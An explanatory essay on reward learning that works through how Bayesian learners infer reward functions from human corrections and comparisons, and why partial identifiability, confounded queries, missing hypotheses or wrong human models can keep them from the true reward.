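# Why a learner may not settle on the true reward function, however many corrections it receives

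## Learning a reward function from corrections, and four ways it can fail

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system infers what a person wants from what the person does. A programmer can define good behaviour for a robot by writing a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes or steps of behaviour, and the robot then searches for behaviour with a high score. For many everyday tasks, however, nobody knows how to write such a rule correctly. In reward learning, the person instead gives feedback by demonstrating the task, comparing two attempts, or pushing the robot's arm when it goes astray, and the system infers a reward function that would account for this feedback. Developers of language models use the same idea in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where people compare pairs of answers and a second model learns from those comparisons to score answers.

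More feedback can bring the learner closer to the true reward function, the one that matches what the person wants, and in simple cases it does so quickly. But this depends on several conditions, and if one of them fails, the thousandth correction may help no more than the tenth.

### Trajectories, features and corrections

Work in this field usually describes a task as a series of decisions. A state is the situation at one moment (for a robot arm, the positions and speeds of its joints), and an action is what the robot does next. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for every state. Following a policy produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions from the start of the task to its end. The reward function scores each step, and a trajectory's return is the sum of these scores. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward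 Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) uses a discount factor to give later steps less weight in the sum, while studies of robot arms often add up the scores over a short task without discounting.

A reward function could in principle give an unrelated number to every step, which would leave far too much to learn. Researchers therefore often describe a trajectory by a few features. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, studied an arm that carries a coffee mug from a cabinet down to a table while a person sits nearby. The features there are quantities such as the mug's distance from the table or its tilt, and the reward is linear in them:

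R(ξ) = θ·Φ(ξ) = θ₁Φ₁(ξ) + θ₂Φ₂(ξ) + …

Here ξ is a trajectory, Φ(ξ) lists the total of each feature along it, and θ lists the weights. The robot knows the features but not the weights, so it only has to learn θ to learn the reward function. The values of θ that the robot considers make up its hypothesis space.

When a person pushes the arm of Losey and colleagues' robot, the robot bends its planned path smoothly towards the push, keeps both ends fixed, and treats the result as the path she would have preferred. If the new path has more of some feature than the original, the robot raises that feature's weight in proportion to the difference. Under a linear reward, only the differences between the paths' features affect which path is better.

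Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, generalised this way of reading a push. They treat most feedback as a choice from a set of options, including options that nobody displayed. A person who switches a robot off has chosen stopping over whatever the robot was about to do. For a physical correction, the options may be every push the person could have made. A simpler version, which they call improvement, has two options, the changed trajectory and the original. From here on, "correction" means this simpler version. Watching and leaving the arm alone is also a choice, in favour of the original trajectory.

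### From a choice to a probability

People do not always pick the better option, so the learner needs a rule for how likely each choice is under each candidate reward function. The usual one is the Boltzmann choice model. For two options, where it goes by the name of the Bradley–Terry model, the rule is

P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β θ·d))

where d is the features of the first option minus those of the second, so that θ·d is the gap in reward between them. Wide gaps produce few mistakes and near-ties produce many. The number β, the inverse temperature, sets how reliable the person is. As Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, explain, a value of 0 describes someone who acts at random and an infinite value someone who always acts optimally. They also point out that only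 the product of β and θ affects the probabilities: doubling every weight and halving β changes nothing. For that reason they fix the length of θ at 1.

Jeon and colleagues derive the Boltzmann model for a person who settles for an option that is, on average, within some margin of the best. Of all the choice rules that fit this description, the Boltzmann model has the maximum entropy, meaning that it assumes as little else as possible. A wider margin gives a smaller β. This derivation makes the model a reasonable default, but it isn't evidence that people choose this way.

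With choice probabilities in hand, the learner can apply Bayes' rule. For two candidates A and B the rule is easiest to follow in terms of log-odds:

ln [P(A | choices) / P(B | choices)] = ln [P(A) / P(B)] + Σ ln [P(choice | A) / P(choice | B)]

The left side is the learner's posterior belief in A relative to B. The first term on the right is that relative belief before any feedback, and each choice adds one term. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, and adding one nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

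Adding the terms up in this way assumes that the choices are independent once the reward function is fixed. Jeon and colleagues make that assumption when they combine several pieces of feedback, and according to *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021), earlier methods that learn during a task also treat corrections as independent. The assumption can easily be false. If someone pushes a second time because her first push fell short, the second push largely repeats the first, and the learner counts the same evidence twice.

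### A robot carrying a cup

The following example uses two of the features from the kitchen task of Bobu and colleagues. The first increases as the cup moves closer to the table, and the second increases as the cup moves farther from a laptop. Under candidate A, with θ = (1, 0), the person wants the cup low and does not care about the laptop. Under candidate B, with θ = (0, 1), she cares only about keeping the cup far from the laptop. The learner starts with a probability of 1/2 on each candidate and uses the true value of β, which is 1.

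The laptop is where the two wishes conflict. One path runs low and close to the laptop, and the other runs high and far from it. The low path has one unit more of the first feature and one unit less of the second than the high path, so d = (1, −1). Each time, the robot starts along one of these paths, and the person either lets it continue or pushes it to the other. Suppose A is true.

| The person settles on | Probability under A | Probability under B | Change in log-odds for A |
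|---|---|---|---|
| the low path | 0.731 | 0.269 | +1 nat |
| the high path | 0.269 | 0.731 | −1 nat |

The average change is 0.731 − 0.269 = 0.462 nats per correction, with a standard deviation of 0.887. After 50 corrections, the mean is about 23 nats, or odds of roughly ten billion to one, and the standard deviation is about 6. A run two standard deviations below the mean still leaves A ahead by about 40,000 to one, and the chance that B ends up level or ahead is around 4 in 10,000.

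A posterior concentrates when, as data accumulate, it puts nearly all its probability on one candidate or a small neighbourhood of candidates. In the cup example it concentrates as it should, even though the person makes about 13 mistakes in 50 choices on average.

### Why the evidence adds up

The figure of 0.462 is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For the choice probabilities under A and B it is

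D(A‖B) = Σ P(choice | A) ln [P(choice | A) / P(choice | B)]

with the sum running over the possible choices. This is the same average as in the cup example: the change in log-odds for each choice, weighted by how often a person with reward A makes that choice. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. So if A is true, the evidence cannot on average favour B, and it favours A whenever the two candidates give different probabilities. Over n independent corrections of the same kind the total drift grows in proportion to n, while the random scatter around it grows only with the square root of n. In the long run the drift wins.

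The rate is positive only if β is above zero and the two candidates disagree about the size of the reward gap, meaning (θ_A − θ_B)·d is not zero. In the cup example that product is 2. When the person faces many different pairs of trajectories, the overall rate is the average over the pairs, weighted by how often each comes up. If only one comparison in a hundred has d = (1, −1) and the rest don't distinguish A from B, the rate falls to 0.0046 nats, and the learner needs 5,000 corrections to get as far as it did with 50.

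An unreliable person slows learning in a similar way. At β = 0.1, each correction provides about 0.005 nats of evidence on average, so 50 corrections provide about 0.25 nats, with a standard deviation of 0.7. The posterior is still certain to concentrate in the limit, but the effect would be too small to notice in an afternoon of corrections.

The formula also assumes that the person has reward A and makes choices according to the Boltzmann model. If the real person's wishes match neither candidate, or if she makes mistakes of a different kind than the model describes, her choices have different probabilities, and the average over them may not be positive.

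### Four failures

One reason a learner may not settle on the true reward function is the kind of feedback it receives. Two reward functions may give the same probability to every choice that this kind of feedback allows. Skalse and colleagues call the reward function partially identifiable in that case, since even infinite data can only narrow it to a set of functions that fit equally well. For instance, comparisons between trajectories of equal length can never reveal a constant added to the reward of every step.

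In other cases, the feedback could distinguish the candidates, but the learner never asks a question that would do so. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid on which a robot may cross a rug on the way to a goal. When the person compares two routes that both reach the goal, her answer can help the robot learn her preference about the rug, but not how much she values the goal. The cup example fails in the same way if a path with one unit more of the first feature always has one unit more of the second. Both candidates then give the same reward gap for every pair of paths, so the learner cannot use the person's choices to distinguish them.

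The true reward function may also be missing from the hypothesis space. For example, the person may care how close the cup comes to her body, but the robot has no feature for that. Bayes' rule divides all of the learner's belief among the hypotheses in the space, leaving no probability that none of them is correct.

Finally, the learner may have the wrong model of how the person answers. Losey and colleagues describe how a person who means to bring the cup nearer to the table can tilt it by accident, because a robot arm with many joints is awkward to push. A robot that treats every change as deliberate then learns a false preference about tilt. Their remedy is to update only the one feature she most probably meant to change. The learner can also be wrong about which options the person was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020)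 gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because she noticed only its flashy wrapping. A robot that assumes she also considered the cheaper, larger packet infers that she likes paying more for fewer peanuts.

These failures differ in whether the learner stays unsure. If the problem is the kind of feedback or the choice of questions, the log-odds between the tied candidates stay where the prior put them, and a learner that keeps a full posterior remains visibly unsure. A missing candidate or a wrong model of the person can be worse, because further corrections may keep favoring a reward function the person does not have until the learner is almost certain of it. The learner cannot distinguish this from having learned the true reward function. Some learners show no doubt at all. The robot of Losey and colleagues, for example, stores only its best estimate of θ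 so that it can react in real time.

### Two senses of coverage

"Coverage" can refer to the queries or to the hypothesis space. Coverage of the queries is how far the behaviours shown to the person include comparisons on which the candidate reward functions disagree. A designer can improve it by showing the person different paths, such as a low one near the laptop and a high one far from it. Coverage of the hypothesis space is whether the candidates include the true reward function, or one close enough to it. Improving it takes a new feature or a richer class of functions. More corrections of the same sort don't improve either kind of coverage.

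Reducing one of these two problems can also worsen the other. Each feature a designer adds creates more candidates, and the person then has to see comparisons in which the new feature varies independently of the old ones. Bobu and colleagues also note that a more expressive hypothesis space is more likely to contain a wrong candidate that explains the person's input fairly well, so that the learner mistakes a gap in the space for slight noise in the person's behaviour. They expect that only a great deal more input would expose the gap.

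### When a wrong reward function does harm

A learner can hold the wrong reward function and still do everything the person wants. Suppose A is true but the learner has settled on θ = (0.8, 0.6). In the example, it still scores the low path 0.2 higher than the high one and takes it, as the person wants. But if the laptop is moved so that the high path gains two units of distance from it for each unit of height, the learner scores the high path 0.4 higher and takes that instead, and the person loses a full unit of true reward. This loss, the true reward forgone by acting on the learned reward function instead of the true one, is called regret. Skalse and colleagues make the general point that ambiguity is harmless for a given use if all the reward functions that fit the data lead to the same result there.

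In simulations, Freedman and colleagues found that the harm can be uneven. They set a true reward function in four small grid worlds, gave the learner a false idea of which demonstrations the person could have given, and ran 24 cases for each of five types of error. The median regret was zero for every type, but for the worst type the mean was about 2.1 and the maximum was 24.7. In that type, the learner wrongly thought the best demonstration was available to the person, and its list of options overlapped only partly with the person's. Regret here is measured against a learner that had the right list, not one that knew the true reward, so it isolates the effect of the false assumption and can be negative. Because these results come from demonstrations in toy worlds, the pattern is more informative than the sizes.

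Calculating regret requires knowing the true reward function, and the kinds of evidence differ most in whether anyone knows it. Theorems establish what must happen with unlimited data if their assumptions hold. In simulations, researchers can measure the error exactly, but the "person" is a program that behaves as its author decided. Robot trials involve real people, who make real mistakes, usually while pursuing a goal that the experimenter assigned. Reward models for language models learn from human judgements on a large scale, but nobody has the true reward function to check them against.

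## Theorems on reward functions that no amount of feedback can separate

Reward learning has always faced the problem that feedback can fit several reward functions equally well. Inverse reinforcement learning, the branch of reward learning that works from demonstrations, goes back to papers by Stuart Russell in 1998 and by Andrew Ng and Russell in 2000. *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) describes the original task as ill-posed because infinitely many reward functions explain an expert's behaviour, however many demonstrations the expert gives. A reward of zero everywhere is always one of them, because it makes every behaviour optimal.

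Economists face the same difficulty when they use dynamic discrete choice models to recover people's preferences from records of their decisions, such as workers' choices between job offers. The models assume that the payoff of each option includes a random shock that only the person choosing can see, and that the person takes the best option. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that if the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution, this is the same statistical model as inverse reinforcement learning for an agent that earns a bonus for acting unpredictably. The two accounts explain the randomness differently but give the same choice probabilities, so no record of states and actions can distinguish them.

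### What a data source leaves open

Skalse and colleagues put the many versions of this problem into one framework. They treat a source of feedback as a function f that takes the true reward function R* and returns everything the learner would know after unlimited data. For comparisons, f(R*) is the probability of each answer to each question, and for demonstrations it is the person's policy. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), no amount of feedback from that source can separate R₁ from R₂. The source therefore divides all reward functions into groups whose members produce the same data. Skalse and colleagues call this division the invariance partition of f. With enough data, a reasonable learner finds the group that contains R*, but it has only its prior for choosing among the reward functions in that group.

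The framework also gives an exact test of whether such ambiguity is harmless. Let g(R) stand for whatever the designer wants to compute from the reward function, such as the best policy for a particular kitchen. The ambiguity does no harm if, for every candidate R′,

f(R′) = f(R*) implies g(R′) = g(R*)

A similar test ranks data sources by ambiguity. If source 1 separates every pair of reward functions that source 2 separates, then source 1 is no more ambiguous than source 2. Anything a learner computes from the data, f(R*), is at least as ambiguous as the data itself. The ranking is partial, because two sources may each separate a pair that the other cannot. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two such sources leaves less ambiguity than either leaves alone.

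### Changes to a reward function that feedback can miss

To describe a group, Skalse and colleagues list the changes that turn one member into another. The best known is potential shaping. It gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential (a different use of Φ from the feature totals of the robot arm), and changes the reward for each step to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s′ is the state that the step leads to and γ is the discount factor. States that end the task have a potential of zero. A trajectory gains each potential on entering a state and loses it again on leaving, so the terms in the middle cancel. Over a full trajectory, only −Φ(s₀) remains, where s₀ is the starting state.

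For example, suppose γ = 0.9 and two paths lead from s₀ to the end of the task, one through state a and one through state b. Let Φ(s₀) = 2, Φ(a) = 6 and Φ(b) = −4.

| | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Step from s₀ to a | 0 | 3.4 |
| Step from a to the end | 10 | 4 |
| Step from s₀ to b | 5 | −0.6 |
| Step from b to the end | 0 | 4 |
| Return of the path through a | 9 | 7 |
| Return of the path through b | 5 | 3 |

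Both returns fall by 2, so the gap between them is still 4. With β = 1, the person prefers the path through a 98.2% of the time under either reward function, so even a million comparisons of the two paths would not change the log-odds between the reward functions. However, the first step towards b has a reward 5 higher than the first step towards a under the original reward function, and 4 lower under the shaped one.

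When an action can have several outcomes, redistribution over successor states raises the reward for some outcomes and lowers it for others, while keeping the expected reward of each action in each state the same. Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number. Masking lets the rewards for a chosen set of steps take any value. If the environment makes a step impossible, the learner never sees evidence about it and can't distinguish reward functions that differ only on that step.

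### What each kind of feedback determines

The table gives the results of Skalse and colleagues for unlimited data in one fixed environment. A fragment is a stretch of behaviour of any length, while a full trajectory begins at a starting state and runs to the end.

| Data source | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations by a person who picks better actions exponentially more often | Potential shaping; redistribution over successor states |
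| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Only the rewards of impossible steps |
| Noisy comparisons of full trajectories | Shaping with the same potential at every starting state; the rewards of unreachable steps |
| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | Positive scaling and the rewards of impossible steps; in some environments, also any change that keeps the steps in the same order of reward and leaves zero at zero |
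| Noiseless comparisons of full trajectories | At least shaping with the same potential at every starting state, positive scaling and the rewards of unreachable steps |
| Noiseless comparisons of lotteries over full trajectories | Exactly the three changes in the row above |

"Noisy" means that the person follows the Boltzmann choice model with a known β. A lottery is a probability distribution over trajectories, which the person judges by its expected return. Demonstrations from a perfectly optimal person leave even more reward functions possible than the feedback in the first row, because the learner can't rule out any change to the reward function that keeps the same actions optimal.

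The result in the second row is encouraging, but it relies on comparisons that seem hard for a person to make. In the example with two paths, comparing only the first steps would distinguish the two reward functions, since the chance that the person prefers the step towards a is 0.7% under the original and 98.2% under the shaped one. But it is hard to imagine how she could judge that step without thinking about where it leads. The theorem also relies on questions such as whether one step is better than no step at all, and it is hard to see how she would answer them.

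Corrections to a robot arm can leave more reward functions indistinguishable than either kind of noisy comparison does. Shaping changes the return of a fragment with n steps by γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀), where s₀ and sₙ are its first and last states. The robot of Losey and colleagues keeps both ends of its path fixed when it bends the path towards a push. If the old and new paths also have the same number of steps, shaping changes both returns by the same amount, so every potential cancels, whatever its value at the start. A learner therefore can't tell from such corrections how much the person values ending in one place rather than another.

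That robot instead avoids most of the ambiguity by considering only weighted sums of a few features, which excludes most shaped versions of its reward function. Econometricians make a comparable assumption about an "anchor" action, which Kang associates with 2002 work by Magnac and Thesmar. In the simplest version, the reward for one action is known in every state. Shaping must then leave that reward unchanged, so in every state Φ(s) must equal γ times the expected potential of the next state after that action. If γ is below 1, only a potential of zero everywhere satisfies this. Such assumptions rule out candidates that the data cannot, but if they are false, they may also rule out the true reward function.

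### Why mistakes carry information

According to the table, a person who makes mistakes can leave less open than one who never does. Under the Boltzmann choice model, the probability P of preferring the first option satisfies

ln [P / (1 − P)] = β × (difference in return)

If a person sometimes errs, unlimited answers to the same question determine P, the probability that she picks one option over the other, and P determines the size of the difference in reward between them. A person who never errs always picks the better option, however small its advantage, so her answers show only the order of the options.

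*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives a case in which the order a person ranks outcomes in is not enough to determine the best action. A safe action gives a reward of 0. A risky action either wins some amount or loses 10, with equal chance. The risky action is worth 0.5 on average if the win is 11 and −0.5 if the win is 9, so it is better than the safe action only in the first case. A person who compares the outcomes without error ranks winning above safety and safety above losing in both cases, so the learner never finds out which action is best.

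With Boltzmann noise and β = 1, she would mistakenly choose the safe outcome over the win about 1.7 times in 100,000 if the win is 11, and about 12 times in 100,000 if it is 9. With unlimited answers, the learner can detect this difference. But if the win is 11, each answer provides an average of only 0.00007 nats of evidence, calculated as for the cup, so the learner needs about 63,000 answers to reach odds of 100 to one. At β = 0.1, when she gets about a quarter of these answers wrong, it needs about 1,200.

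The benefit depends on how mistakes vary with the gap. If a person chose the worse option one time in ten regardless of the gap, the frequencies would reveal only the order. If the noise in her judgments followed a bell curve, the frequencies would carry information about the gaps, but a learner using the Boltzmann formula would misread it. For example, choice rates of 98.2% and 73.1% imply gaps in a ratio of 4 to 1 under the Boltzmann model and about 3.4 to 1 under a bell curve. Not knowing β matters less, because it only prevents the learner from detecting positive scaling, which does not change the best policy.

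### Preferences based on summed reward, and on regret

Knox and colleagues criticise an assumption behind most work on learning from preferences, namely that a person comparing two short segments of behaviour adds up the reward in each. They prove that in three situations, preferences formed this way may fail to determine the best policy.

Feedback can fail to separate two reward functions even when the answers are noiseless and the outcomes are not random. Suppose an agent can end the task at once for a reward of −10, or move to a second state and end it from there. If each step of the longer route costs 4, the total is −8 and the longer route is better. If each step costs 6, the total is −12 and the direct exit is better. In both cases, a person who compares single steps without error ranks each step of the longer route above the direct exit, since these comparisons leave out the fact that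 the longer route takes two steps.

The second failure occurs in tasks whose length can vary, with or without noise. A robot that loses 1 per step hurries to its goal. If every step's reward rises by 2, the robot earns 1 per step and does best by never arriving. Comparisons between segments of equal length cannot reveal the added constant. Knox and colleagues ran into this problem in grid worlds that ended at a goal, where the summed-reward model performed catastrophically until they added a stopgap fix.

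The third concerns the discount factor γ, which sets how much weight the person gives to later rewards. If each segment is a single step, discounting has no effect on the answers, so the learner cannot infer γ. In the example with two paths, the original reward function gives the path through a the higher discounted total at γ = 0.9 (9 against 5), but the path through b the higher total at γ = 0.4 (5 against 4). Knox and colleagues point out that the best-known uses of preference learning for language models have segments of length one.

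These proofs are compatible with Skalse and colleagues' theorem on noisy fragments, which assumes a known discount factor and allows comparisons between fragments of different lengths. For example, comparing one step with no step would reveal the added constant. Learners usually receive comparisons between fragments of equal length, so the negative results are closer to practice.

As an alternative, Knox and colleagues suggest that people judge a segment by how far its actions fall short of the best ones available. They define the regret of a segment σ as

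regret(σ) = Σ [V*(s) − Q*(s, a)]

with the sum running over its steps. V*(s) is the best expected return from state s, and Q*(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a there and acting optimally afterwards. (This is a score for behaviour that the person sees, and differs from the regret of a learner that acts on a wrong reward function.)

An optimal action adds nothing to the sum, and any other action adds a positive amount, so the person ranks segments made up of optimal actions highest. Once the learner knows which segments these are, it knows the optimal actions in every state, and hence the set of optimal policies. The proof holds with or without noise, and even when the learner does not know the discount factor. It guarantees that the learner finds a reward function that produces the right behaviour in the environment where the person gave her answers, but not that this function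 is unique.

The regret model also requires people to recognise optimal behaviour. Knox and colleagues used a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid to test how well the model describes real choices. They taught people the rewards in dollars, asked them to compare short segments, and kept 1,812 answers from 50 people who had understood the task. They measured prediction error by cross-entropy loss, on which blind guessing scores 0.69. The summed-reward model scored 0.62 and the regret model 0.57, so regret described people's choices better, though neither model came close to predicting them reliably. When the researchers trained on sets of about 180 answers or more, both models always produced nearly optimal policies. Regret had its clearest advantage with fewer answers. The summed-reward model did well partly because Knox and colleagues had collected a second batch of comparisons only to help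 it. Without that batch, it led to worse results than a random policy.

### When the environment changes

Most of these ambiguities are harmless as long as the learner stays in the environment where it received the feedback. Skalse and colleagues conclude that demonstrations and noisy comparisons are each enough to compute an optimal policy there, but noiseless comparisons are not. Potential shaping remains harmless even when the learner moves to an environment with different transition probabilities, provided the discount factor stays the same. Ng and co-authors proved in 1999 that potential shaping never changes which policies are optimal.

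Redistribution over successor states changes the rewards for an action's possible outcomes but keeps their average the same. Suppose that under the true reward function, a gamble gives +10 or −10 with equal chance, and a safe action gives 1. A rival reward function gives 0 for both outcomes of the gamble and still gives 1 for the safe action. The gamble is worth 0 on average under both functions, so a person with either one behaves identically. With β = 1, that person takes the safe action 73.1% of the time, and no number of demonstrations can separate the two functions.

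If the chance of the good outcome rises to 90%, the true value of the gamble is 9 − 1 = 8, but it is still worth 0 under the rival reward function. A learner that has settled on the rival function therefore chooses the safe option and loses 7 in expected true reward.

Other reward functions that fit the demonstrations are worse. Let x be the reward for the good outcome and y the reward for the bad one. The demonstrations require only that 0.5x + 0.5y = 0, so the gamble can have any value L under the new odds. Setting 0.9x + 0.1y = L gives x = 1.25L and y = −1.25L. For example, rewards of −125 for the good outcome and +125 for the bad one fit the old behaviour perfectly but give the improved gamble a value of −100.

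Skalse and colleagues prove the general version. Whatever expected rewards we assign to the actions whose outcome probabilities differ between the old environment and the new one, some reward function gives those actions the assigned values in the new environment and still fits the old data exactly. As in the gamble, this is possible because two different sets of odds impose two separate equations on the rewards of the outcomes, and both can hold at once. The result covers every data source that a learner could compute from the expected returns of actions, including demonstrations by people who act optimally or noisily.

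How worrying this is depends on the learner, the size of the rewards and the kind of feedback. The theorem establishes that a badly wrong candidate exists, but whether the learner picks it depends on its prior or on which solutions its algorithm tends to find. If the odds only move to 51:49, a fitting reward function needs x = 50L, so a designer who can limit rewards to between −10 and 10 also limits the value of the gamble to between −0.2 and 0.2. A person who compares trajectories after the gamble has played out sees the good and bad outcomes separately, so her answers distinguish rewards of +10 and −10 from rewards of 0 and 0. If she stops the robot before the outcome is known, she is responding to the odds, and her correction has the same weakness as a demonstration.

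This is a problem for the regret-based model of Knox and colleagues. Because the model scores actions by their expected returns, a person who follows it gives the same answers under the true reward function and the rival one, so she gives the learner enough information to act well under the old odds but not under the new ones. People who judge by summed reward can provide the information the learner needs in the changed environment, even though their answers may be a poorer guide in the original one.

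Feedback from several environments is a better remedy than forbidding rewards that depend on an action's outcome, because each new set of odds adds another equation that the rewards must satisfy. Forbidding such rewards would prevent redistribution and leave the learner with no competing candidates. But the learner would store a single value of 0 for the gamble, keep it when the odds changed, and still lose 7.

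### Choosing among all the reward functions that fit

The test in terms of f and g gives a yes-or-no answer. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) object that it treats a trivial disagreement between candidate reward functions the same as a disastrous one. They also criticise the usual practice of picking an arbitrary reward function that fits the data and acting as if it were the true one.

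Their alternative keeps the whole feasible set, meaning all the reward functions consistent with the feedback. For each decision x that the learner could make, it asks how large the loss could be if the least favourable member of the set were the true one. It then chooses the decision for which this worst-case loss is smallest:

x = arg min over x′ of [max over r in the feasible set of Loss(r, x′)]

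Lazzati and Metelli call the remaining worst-case loss the "uninformativeness" of the feedback for that use. A large value is a sign that the learner needs more feedback before it acts.

In the gamble, suppose that rewards lie between −10 and 10 and that the learner knows the safe action gives 1. With the odds at 90:10, the reward functions that fit the feedback give the gamble a value anywhere from −8 to 8. Always playing safe could earn the learner 7 less than the best policy, and always gambling could earn it 9 less. The robust policy gambles with probability 7/16, which reduces the worst-case shortfall to about 3.9. But the learner is hedging because it doesn't know what the person wants, and a person who does know would find it strange to gamble 44% of the time.

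Lazzati and Metelli give one illustrative experiment, which simulates a road with three kinds of object that a fictional Alice values at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. From six pieces of feedback, the learner must estimate how much more return one policy gives her than another. The true difference is 0.39. The reward functions consistent with the feedback, called the feasible set, give values from −0.62 to 1.02, so the algorithm takes the midpoint, 0.20, with a worst-case error of 0.82. An arbitrary choice from the set could be wrong by about 1.64.

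The worst-case error halves because the estimate is the midpoint of the interval instead of an endpoint, which would happen in any problem of this form. We can infer little about typical errors from this, and since the interval contains zero, the learner still cannot tell which policy Alice prefers. The interval itself is more useful because it lets the designer see how much uncertainty remains after the feedback, but it depends on error-free answers. The algorithm treats each comparison as a strict constraint on the reward function, so a single mistaken answer can exclude the true reward function, and the bound may then fail.

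### What infinite data leave out

A feasible set is also hard to learn. Lazzati and colleagues prove that learning it from demonstrations can require observing the expert at least once in every state. In their proof, the expert either takes the same action everywhere or takes a different one in a single state. The feasible set differs between these cases, so a learner that has missed even one state cannot tell which set is correct. The result holds even if the reward is linear in known features. The requirement is hard to meet for a car or a helicopter, where the number of states is enormous.

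To get around this, they measure how badly a reward function fits, instead of only whether it fits. Their measure, reward compatibility, is the best return possible under that reward function minus the return that the expert's behaviour earns under it. Suppose an expert eats a muffin when cake and soup are also available. Two candidate reward functions both value the cake at 1 and the soup at 0, but the first values the muffin at 0.99 and the second values it at 0. Neither is in the feasible set, because both make cake the best choice, but the first scores 0.01 and the second scores 1. With linear features, the amount of data needed to score a candidate accurately depends on the number of features rather than the number of states. The method makes the ambiguity easier to work with but does not reduce it, and a reward of zero everywhere still fits perfectly.

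Most of these theorems also assume that a single number ranks all options and that the person always gives an answer. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, let the person say that two options are incomparable, for instance when one is faster and the other safer. They argue that this answer is informative, although researchers commonly discard it, as Knox and colleagues did when they dropped every "can't tell" from their data. With several objectives, however, the learner has more to infer, and there is usually no single best policy.

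Skalse and colleagues also assume that the learner has the right model of how the person produces answers, though they consider this unlikely. Their results further require every possible comparison of the relevant kind to come up again and again. A real learner asks about only a small selection of trajectories, so what it can learn depends on which ones it shows the person.

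## Theorems on candidates that the questions asked do not separate

Even when a kind of feedback can identify the true reward function, the learner may fail to identify it if the questions asked do not separate it from other candidates. In the cup example, the laptop stood where keeping the cup low conflicted with keeping it away from the laptop. Now suppose the laptop stands on a shelf above the table. Lowering the cup also moves it away from the laptop, so the low path has one unit more of both features than the high path, and d = (1, 1). Candidate A, with θ = (1, 0), and candidate B, with θ = (0, 1), both give a reward gap of 1. Under either candidate, the person chooses the low path 73.1% of the time, so each choice adds ln(0.731/0.731) = 0 to the log-odds. The learner's belief in A therefore stays at 1/2 however many corrections it receives.

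Features that vary together in this way are confounded. A few exceptions are enough in principle to tell them apart. But if only one correction in a hundred trades one feature against the other, the learner needs 5,000 corrections instead of 50, and the chance that a run of 50 includes no exceptions is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%.

A tie therefore has to be defined relative to the questions asked. Drago and colleagues call two models of the person observationally equivalent if they predict the same answers on pairs drawn from a given distribution. The same two models may predict different answers on pairs drawn from another distribution.

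### The query matrix

A learner with continuous weights has infinitely many candidates to separate. Take any two of them, θ and θ′, and let v = θ − θ′. On a comparison with feature difference d, they disagree about the reward gap by v·d. The average of the squared disagreement over n comparisons is

vᵀMv, where M = (1/n) Σ d dᵀ

Here d dᵀ is the square table of products of the entries of d, and M is the average of these tables. If vᵀMv is zero, the two candidates predict the same answer to every question asked. If it is small but not zero, the learner takes longer to tell them apart.

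| Comparisons in the data | Entries of M | Value for the total, θ₁ + θ₂ | Value for the balance, θ₁ − θ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (1, 1) | 1, 1; 1, 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 99% (1, 1) and 1% (1, −1) | 1, 0.98; 0.98, 1 | 1.98 | 0.02 |
| Half of each | 1, 0; 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last two columns give vᵀMv for a v of length 1 that changes only the total of the weights or only the balance between them. With the data in the middle row, if A is true, the learner needs 99 times as many corrections to estimate the balance as precisely as the total. With the data in the top row, every θ whose weights add up to 1 fits perfectly, including (3, −2), under which the person wants the cup near the laptop. If β is known, fixing the length of θ at 1, as Bobu and colleagues do, leaves only A and B of these, and both fit the data equally well.

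Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, use this matrix to bound the error of maximum likelihood, the standard method of choosing the weights that make the observed answers most probable. With k features and a constant C, the estimate θ̂ satisfies

√[(θ̂ − θ*)ᵀ M (θ̂ − θ*)] ≤ C √[(k + ln(1/δ)) / n]

with probability at least 1 − δ, where θ* is the true θ. The bound shrinks as n grows, so in this sense the method converges. But M weights the error on the left, and an error in a direction where M is zero does not count. If all the comparisons are (1, 1), B is a perfect estimate of A by this measure.

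For a language model, Zhu and colleagues use the pre-trained network's output just before its last layer as the features. There may be thousands of features, and if there are fewer comparisons than features, M must be zero in some direction.

### What decides between candidates that fit

In a direction where M is zero, a Bayesian learner keeps its prior. Suppose it starts with an independent bell-curve prior on each of two weights, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Unlimited (1, 1) corrections fix the total of the weights at 1, but the difference between them keeps its initial standard deviation of 1.4. Anyone who inspects the posterior can therefore see that the corrections have not determined the difference.

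Many learners store a single estimate instead, and some detail of the method determines which one. A common form of regularisation penalises the sum of the squared weights, which selects (0.5, 0.5) from the candidates that fit. The selection depends on the units of measurement. If the software records distance from the laptop in units half as large, d becomes (1, 2) and the same penalty selects (0.2, 0.4), so the laptop accounts for 80% of the reward gap. Gradient descent from zero gives the same result without any penalty, because every update is a multiple of d. In a neural network, the architecture, the starting weights and the training procedure influence the selection, and it is much harder to predict which of the confounded features the network will rely on.

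A point estimate's predictions can also hide the ambiguity. When the laptop is back on the table and the low path runs close to it, the estimate (0.5, 0.5) predicts that the person will pick each path with probability 50%. A Bayesian learner that is undecided between A and B predicts the same, since 50% is the average of 73.1% and 26.9%. But the Bayesian learner has a reason to ask her, because its two candidates disagree. The point estimate represents her as indifferent, so asking her seems a waste of time.

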